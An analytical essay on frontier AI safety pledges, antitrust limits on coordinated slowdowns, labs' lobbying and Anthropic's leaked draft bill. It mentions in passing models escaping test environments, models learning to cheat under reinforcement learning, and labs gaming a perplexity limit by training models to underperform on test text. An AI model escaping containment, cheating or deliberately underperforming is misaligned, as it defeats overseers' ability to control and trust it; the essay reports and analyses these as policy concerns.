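The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, nine of which had signed the 2023 White House commitments or still stood by them soon afterwards. The newcomers included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, xAI, and Zhipu from China. The opening paragraphs repeat all eight of the 2023 commitments in slightly different words, so those paragraphs added no new commitments for the nine companies.

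The companies' new promise was to set thresholds for severe risks and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company also had to publish a safety framework with its thresholds and safeguards before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published scaling policies, so they had to do little more than revise them to keep the promise of a framework. Most of the other signatories had to write one. METR's list of twelve companies with published policies in December 2025 includes NVIDIA and Magic, which were not among the original 16 signatories, so it covers at most ten of the 16. Although publishing a document is about the easiest promise to check, by METR's count at least six signatories, including Zhipu, had not kept it ten months after the deadline.

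The promise to hold back a model is firmer than anything in the 2023 text, and it makes no exception for careless rivals. On paper it is stricter than the policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later used to carry it out, since both let the company take rivals' weak safeguards into account. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so the level of danger that triggers the promise can differ for each of the 16 signatories. A company could set its threshold so high that it would never have to hold back a model.

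The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach to any of the paragraphs, apparently including the one about holding back a model, provided they explained the change publicly. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped most of its duty to pause in February 2026, so it could argue that it had followed the Seoul procedure.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), written by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, compares them with the Seoul commitments. Like the Seoul signatories, the Chinese companies promised safety teams, red-teaming and more openness about what their models can do. They did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable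 risk or to hold back a model that crossed one. Chinese rules in force since 2023 already required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, so some of the testing was compulsory, although those rules deal largely with content.

### The White House Accord of 2026

Six company leaders signed the Accord with President Trump: those of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

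- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

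No layer of the Accord requires a company to hold back a model. After a bad audit, the company must fix the problem but can keep selling the model in the meantime. In that respect the Accord is weaker than the Seoul text of two years earlier.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had previously promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI already had a board committee for safety oversight. The Accord probably added more new commitments for the companies that had done less, which makes it a modest version of what Amodei wanted when he asked governments to make his rivals match Anthropic.

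The signatories gave no dates in September, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

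The dates make the Accord much easier to check. In January anybody will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company still working on it will have missed the deadline. But the Accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish, and each company writes its own minimum standards. The board meeting is only a public goal, though it is where somebody with power over the chief executive would hear the results.

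It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories did not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough audit, and another with a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that these definitions are missing. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. Labs that may choose their own auditors can reward the least demanding ones, which could draw auditors into the same kind of race that the audits are meant to restrain among labs.

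A government task force oversees these pledges. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told labs in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Accord attaches no penalty to this apparent threat.

| Pledge | Clause | Class | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Red-team new models | Mutual commitment | Little for labs that already did so |
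| White House, 2023 | Protect unreleased weights | Mutual commitment | Cannot tell, because companies publish so little |
| White House, 2023 | Advance safety research and privacy | Public goal | Nothing definite |
| Seoul, 2024 | Publish a safety framework | Mutual commitment | A new document for most signatories |
| Seoul, 2024 | Hold back a model if its risks stay above the threshold | Mutual commitment | A duty to stop, at a level each company sets |
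| China, 2024 | Form safety teams and test models | Mutual commitment | Cannot tell, since the law already required some testing |
| Accord, 2026 | Hire an auditor by 31 December | Mutual commitment | An outside check, where a company had none |
| Accord, 2026 | Set minimum internal standards by 31 January | Mutual commitment | A deadline, for standards each company writes |
| Accord, 2026 | Aim to convene the board committee by 31 January | Public goal | A date to aim for |

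### Why a pledge without penalties can attract the wrong firms

If the public can't tell careful companies from careless ones, and a pledge gives every signatory the same credential, careless companies gain the most from signing because they have the most to hide. If nobody punishes them for ignoring the pledge, they give up nothing by signing. Careful companies then vouch for careless ones without meaning to, and the credential loses its value, a problem economists call adverse selection.

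The best-known test of joint pledges comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. For the first decade or so, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

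Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same industry, because a large chemical works will emit more than a small paint factory however well its owners run it.

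Members were dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after the programme began. Since companies chose whether to belong, King and Lenox couldn't rule out that members would have improved slowly anyway. But their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the codes made members cleaner.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by almost 16 per cent. In a companion paper on industrial accidents, they found that membership cut their likelihood by about 69 per cent. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A pledge without penalties may work quite well when breaking it would hurt the signatory anyway.

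If that carries over to AI, the promise to stop models from hacking into other systems is one of the more believable parts of the Accord, because such an incident embarrasses the lab and can lead to a court case against it. A small increase in the chance that someone uses a model to make a weapon is more like routine pollution, because most of the harm would fall on other people and might be impossible to trace.

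Programmes with some means of enforcement have done better. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found that explicit sanctions such as expulsion helped to keep out the worst polluters. Even fairly weak enforcement can help. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires no particular level of emissions. A plant needs an outside audit to get the certificate and can lose it later, but the audits stay private. They found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than similar plants without a certificate.

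The Accord provides for an outside audit but not for expulsion. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses three conditions to test accountability: outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to demand reasons, and that body must be able to impose consequences. American medical regulators meet all three, since they can recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it. Under the Accord, the auditor and the board committee could meet the first two, at least inside the company, but nobody outside the company can impose consequences.

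The comparison with the chemical industry has limits. Hundreds of obscure companies could use Responsible Care to avoid scrutiny, whereas the Accord has six signatories that journalists write about every day. Governments also chose whom to invite, so a careless lab couldn't join on its own initiative. And the companies that signed first had the best scores in 2023, which is the opposite of what we would expect from adverse selection. However, those scores measure disclosure, and a company that signed to avoid scrutiny would also be good at disclosure.

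The Accord's timing looks familiar. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the Accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If lawmakers agree with Sacks, the signatories will have gained some protection from regulation while giving up little, whatever their reasons for signing.

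### A proposal for shared limits

None of the three pledges limits how capable a model may become. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed that labs agree on such limits. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would govern how far AI may exceed human ability and would change over time. To exceed a limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but this is a statement of preference. The limits are so far only a proposed mutual commitment.

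A limit needs a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or fragment of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and the passage has N of them, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>).

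A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At one in two, its perplexity would be 2, and lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it is a single number, is easy to measure, and falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, so a lab can estimate before a training run whether the result will cross a limit. But it is an odd measure of distance from human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small models of the time. Any useful limit would have to be far beyond the human level, and somebody would have to decide what each further step meant in practice.

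Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at tasks such as fixing a program without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way without breaking the agreement, but it would rely more on a kind of training in which models sometimes learn to cheat. A lab could also game the limit by training a model to predict the test passages slightly worse than it is able to.

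Kaplan objects to the measure used, not to the idea of limits. Amodei's checkpoints, which tie safeguards to specific abilities, make it harder for a lab to comply on paper while evading them in practice, but they depend on more judgement. Each lab will also be tempted to favour a measure by which its rivals reach the limit first, so it helps that Kaplan published figures with his criticism.

### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

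On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They argued that the companies' leaders had in effect made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have long treated a deal between rivals to limit output as one of the clearest cases. If labs slowed down together, customers could sue, arguing that they were paying the same price for worse models. The weakest part of their case would be showing that the labs had agreed to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by companies is not enough to show an agreement,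 since each may have decided alone. Rugaber and colleagues quote Altman saying that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI can lawfully decide that by itself, but the decision would be much riskier legally if it had promised Anthropic to make it.

Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the law doesn't let an industry restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down would be making much the same argument. They could argue that their agreement differs because it sets a safety standard and leaves them free to compete in every other way. A checkpoint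 would fit that description better than a general limit on capability.

American courts protect companies that jointly petition the government, even for a rule that restrains competition. Labs may therefore campaign together for a compulsory slowdown they might not be allowed to arrange privately.

Government encouragement does not fully protect labs from antitrust suits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps to lead the task force. His agency is therefore unlikely to object to those meetings. Ee and O'Brien similarly suggested in 2023 that White House support might ease worries about sharing safety information. But private customers can also sue for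 three times their losses. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge of a scheme doesn't make it lawful unless a statute says so.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right, because labs can test models, publish results and admit evaluators without any agreement, but promising each other to delay a model carries legal risk. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question of a waiver to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since a waiver for safety could also protect a cartel of the largest labs. But guidance would not stop a suit like the one in September.

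### Why a conditional promise needs inspection and permission

The usual way to keep restraint from putting a lab at a disadvantage is to promise it on condition that rivals do the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that two labs each get 4 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both labs would prefer to slow down together. But a lab that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect 4p from slowing down and 2p + 1 from racing, so it should slow down only if p is above one half. Two labs that both want restraint will therefore race if each thinks the other will probably break its promise.

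Inspection raises p by letting an honest lab prove that it is keeping its word. Now suppose that slowing down together also exposes each lab to lawsuits with an expected cost of 1. Joint restraint is then worth 3 instead of 4, and slowing down yields 3p, which can't exceed 2p + 1 even if the lab is certain that its rival will slow down too. Inspection alone therefore can't make slowing down the better choice, and neither can a legal waiver alone if p stays at 0.3.

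Some labs may be less well-meaning. If racing alone were worth 5 to a lab, it would do better by racing, whatever it believed about its rival. Inspection could then expose a breach of the pledge, but preventing one would require a penalty or a rival able to respond quickly.

Inspecting a slowdown also conflicts with getting permission for it. To check a slowdown, somebody has to know what each lab is training, how much computing power it is using and when it plans to launch, and competitors in a cartel would exchange the same details. An independent inspector could collect this information and tell the other labs only whether each one was within the limit. Embedded evaluators could do part of this work, but they would need access to unreleased models, where cheating would be easiest to hide, and permission to report a breach to the other labs.

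An antitrust waiver from the US government would protect the labs only under American law. The European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition in its market, and the American labs sell there. Chinese labs could ignore the agreement unless their government joined it, so a promise conditional on every serious rival complying would need inspectors in China as well.

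## Whom would the rules that labs ask governments for bind?

Unlike a joint pledge, a law can cover companies that never signed anything and can carry penalties, and labs that obey it don't need an antitrust waiver. But a lab that lobbies for a law can propose a rule that limits itself, a rule that mostly limits others, or an exemption from existing rules, and one letter to a government may include all three.

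### What four labs asked the White House for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy that it would publish in July. It asked what would sustain American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. By mid-March it had received more than 10,000 responses, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

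The table sorts a sample of the labs' main requests. Only a rule that applies to all labs would limit the lab that asked for it. Duties on government, limits on foreign rivals, and relief from other laws are other-binding. Relief from other laws belongs in this group because it takes power from state legislatures or income from copyright owners.

| Class | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
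| Rule for all | None | Security standards for labs, which government and industry would write together | None | None |
| Duty on government | Build energy supply and use more AI | Test models for national security risks, and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Build energy supply, fund research and use more AI | Support open models |
| Limit on foreign rivals | Keep Chinese AI equipment out of allied countries | Tighten controls on chip exports | None | None |
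| Relief from other laws | Override state AI laws, and protect training on copyrighted work | None | Override state AI laws, protect training on copyrighted work, and lighten export controls | Override state AI laws, protect training on copyrighted work, and leave open models unrestricted |

Anthropic came closest to proposing a limit on itself, but it asked for standards that nobody had yet written. OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield labs from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary access to their models, though the labs could later withdraw that access.

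Each list fits the business of the company that wrote it. Google sells cloud computing abroad and objected that the export rules then in force put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers. Tighter chip controls would do Anthropic little harm and would hold back its Chinese competitors. Meta was giving its model weights away and wanted no limits on doing so.

These responses are weak evidence about what the labs wanted overall, because the White House had asked how to remove burdens. A company that favoured strict safety rules had little reason to argue for them in its submission.

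### Positions on three state bills

State bills give better evidence, because a lab has to take a position on text it didn't write. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, mainly to stop the state from enforcing its standards before any harm had occurred. After the legislature accepted many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

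A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other labs already followed. OpenAI asked California to treat labs that complied with certain federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules. Meta called the law a positive step after he signed it.

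SB 53 applied to all frontier labs, though its requirements were light. Anthropic had to change very little to comply, so a critic could say it gave up nothing by endorsing the law. But the law also made Anthropic's existing practices harder to abandon, and Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy only five months after the signing.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised its definitions and worried that its multi-million-dollar fines would endanger smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after obtaining changes that largely replaced the ban with disclosure duties like California's. Anthropic and OpenAI both then welcomed it. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was giving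 his own money to a political group that had announced a campaign against the bill's author, Alex Bores.

The labs were therefore friendlier to the bills that changed their conduct least. Anthropic was more willing than the other three to support a state law, and in June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a plan in Congress to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. The plan would have spared Anthropic some legal costs.

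### Why would a company want regulation?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledged that advocating regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture, meaning the use of public rules for private gain. Economists have worked out in some detail how a company could gain from a rule it also has to obey.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman point out that a company can hurt its competitors by raising their costs, without cutting its own prices. For example, it can back a product standard that they find harder to meet. This can be profitable even if the standard raises the company's own costs, and even if no competitor goes out of business. The company gains as long as the market price rises by more than its own average cost.

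Suppose a law costs every lab $20 million a year in staff, tests and audits, whatever its size. A large lab and a small one each keep 10 per cent of their revenue as profit.

| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the law | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of the law as a share of revenue | 0.2 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Result after the law | Profit of $980 million | Loss of $10 million |

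So far the large lab has only lost money. But the small lab now has to raise its prices or leave the market, which may let the large lab charge more. If the large lab's sales volume stays the same, it comes out ahead when

percentage rise in price > compliance cost / revenue,

which here means a rise of more than 0.2 per cent. If prices go up by 0.5 per cent, the large lab collects an extra $50 million and pays $20 million for compliance. It makes $30 million a year from a law that it can truthfully describe as a cost to itself.

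The example is less worrying for frontier AI than it looks, because the largest labs compete mainly with one another and $20 million is trivial for all of them. Losing a small lab might therefore not raise prices. Legislators can also exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, does this in tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), all developers of models above a certain computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Only those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit. Continuous outside verification starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

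The small lab in the example spends about $90 million a year in total, so it would fall far below the middle tier. One reason for linking coverage to spending, according to a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, is that smaller companies can build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

A fixed cost that falls on every lab therefore does fairly little to disadvantage the rivals that matter most to a frontier lab. Rules that restrict a rival's business model, such as a ban on publishing weights, would disadvantage them more.

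In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win support. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, and their moral objection to Sunday drinking made a respectable public case. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had reason to want the same laws, which shut their legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought that a rule with both kinds of supporter was especially likely to pass and to last.

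The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023. In his version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups are the bootleggers. Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument. His two groups can overlap at AI labs, where the same executive may both sincerely fear the technology and stand to profit from rules on it.

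Whatever the motives behind a rule, its form often matters more than its existence. When Congress tightened air pollution law in 1977, it in effect made new coal power stations install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if they could have met a sensible limit by burning low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have bought low-sulphur coal from the West. Both groups could support a clean air law, but the scrubber requirement mainly suited the coal producers.

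### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill was meant to turn the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals from June, into legislative language. Also in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had argued that lawmakers were moving far too slowly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for dangers in cybersecurity and biology, loss of control, and automated research.

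The draft would require frontier labs to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) also says the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

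Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block a model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from an evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

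Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess each lab and its models. Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of the listed kinds, it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours after completing its assessment.

The draft would also preempt, or override, some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft would not affect child safety and civil rights laws.

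Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The Act grew out of an earlier discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists Republican and Democratic sponsors for the Act but shows it still before House committees in September.

| Provision | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies blocking | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Nearly the same numbers, but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts such as theft by an unsupervised model |
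| Who can block a model | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce, with review afterwards |
| Who can be an evaluator | Anyone who registers and self-certifies | Organisations that Commerce licenses |
| Can Commerce set standards later? | No | Yes, for safety frameworks and evaluators |
| State law | Overrides state laws on frontier safety, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides state laws on frontier safety |
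| Whistleblowers | Labs must protect them | No way for them to report violations |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets much stricter terms for evaluators than Anthropic's draft. An evaluator applying for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan showing how it will measure risk and which qualified people will do the work. The Commerce Department must revoke the licence if models that the evaluator verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The risk of losing the licence gives evaluators a reason to be strict that Anthropic's draft doesn't provide.

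Commerce could block a model without first going to court under the FRONTIER Act, but not under Anthropic's draft. Suppose an evaluator finds on a Monday that a model already on sale could help users release a dangerous virus, and tells Commerce by Thursday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model that day on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prepare its own case and persuade a judge, and the model could stay on sale until it succeeded.

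### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected the draft's evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, but it would be much harder to correct in a federal law, because the draft gives Commerce no power to set standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a bill overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

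Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. That isn't quite fair, because Commerce would already have to show an imminent risk of severe harm. But once a judge accepts that a model may soon kill more than 50 people, it is hard to see why the developer's losses should count against blocking it. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for courts to restrict a dangerous model than it is now.

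According to the Bot Mutiny summary, TechCrunch complained that the draft's risks are some distance from the hacking incidents that alarmed people in the summer of 2026. None of those incidents seems to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, which suggests that Commerce would have found it hard to argue that the draft covered them. The draft might still have applied, since a judge could infer a large future risk from a small incident.

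Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the risk thresholds came from California law and that he was open to reconsidering them.

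He conceded less on blocking. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can in emergencies over workplace safety or chemicals, but argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while losing control of a powerful model could be permanent, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz also said that even in workplace emergencies a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that the government's only source of information inside a lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had chosen.

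Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse. During the summer, the government used export controls to shut down two of the company's most advanced models after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". A company can reasonably want a judge to check officials who can do that. But the FRONTIER Act limits the same power by requiring written findings, expiry dates and a burden of proof on the Secretary, without leaving the public exposed while a court decides. The critics have the better argument on both blocking and evaluators.

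Their preferred bill, the FRONTIER Act, also has faults. It too would override state safety laws, and it lacks a reporting route for whistleblowers. The advocacy group ARI criticised both in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The Secretary's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which partly matches Anthropic's ban on action by other agencies. Commerce could raise the Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, so the law could miss a dangerous model if better algorithms let a company train it with less computing power. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing about Anthropic's draft, thinks its provisions on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act.

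The draft contains two kinds of clauses. The duties to write frameworks, submit to evaluation and report incidents are rules for all, because they would apply to every frontier lab. The clauses that would stop states and other federal agencies from suspending models are other-binding demands, because they restrict governments and relieve labs. That relief would help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so the draft fits the theory of raising rivals' costs poorly. If self-interest shaped the draft, Anthropic was trying to protect itself from the government.

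Responsibility for the text is disputed too. In October an Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December Amodei admitted mistakes in the process. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the language, that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task. Even if that is true, the offices that received the draft had no way of knowing it. If one of them had introduced the text as a bill, the bill would have had Anthropic's support.

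### The five principles of November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for federal legislation on frontier AI. He argued that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were safe. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the fullest account of what each principle would require.

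| Principle | Compared with Anthropic's present practice | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Probably stricter, since its policy requires a risk report only every three to six months | Rule for all |
| Submit models to mandatory testing, and let the government block releases, training and internal use | Much stricter, since its policy gives no outsider the power to block a model | Rule for all |
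| Give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee | About the same | Rule for all, though most of the new work falls on rivals |
| Obey a speed limit that prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement | Stricter, if the wait is as long as Amodei suggests | Rule for all |
| Slow the advance of AI capabilities across the industry | Cannot tell until somebody designs the limit | Rule for all, if the design is even-handed |

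The principle on testing differs most from the October draft. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for risks in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", with no mention of imminence, 50 victims or $1 billion. Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This is much closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a court petition. He would also let the government stop training and internal use, so a lab could lose a project it had already spent heavily on.

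Amodei's position on state law also differs from the draft. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted to keep existing liability law, under which a lab that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm it causes. Obeying the new rules would not be a defence. A company looking for relief would have asked for protection from lawsuits, which is among the most valuable things a regulated industry can get.

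For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period before a lab could use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. According to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, he had in mind a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic was adopting on its own.

Which labs such a rule would burden most depends on how it defines "significantly greater capabilities." If a new model is compared with every other model in the industry, the leading lab would do most of the waiting, and its rivals could catch up in the meantime. If it is compared only with the same lab's previous model, every lab would have to wait, and the burden would be greatest for labs that often release large improvements. A lab could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them significant alone, unless the law counted them together.

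The essay also contains demands on others. Besides export controls, Amodei wanted to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's own product from imitation. If he is right that American labs can slow down only while they are ahead, the rules for all labs depend partly on the demands on China. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic would benefit from those demands even if Congress never passed the rules for all labs.

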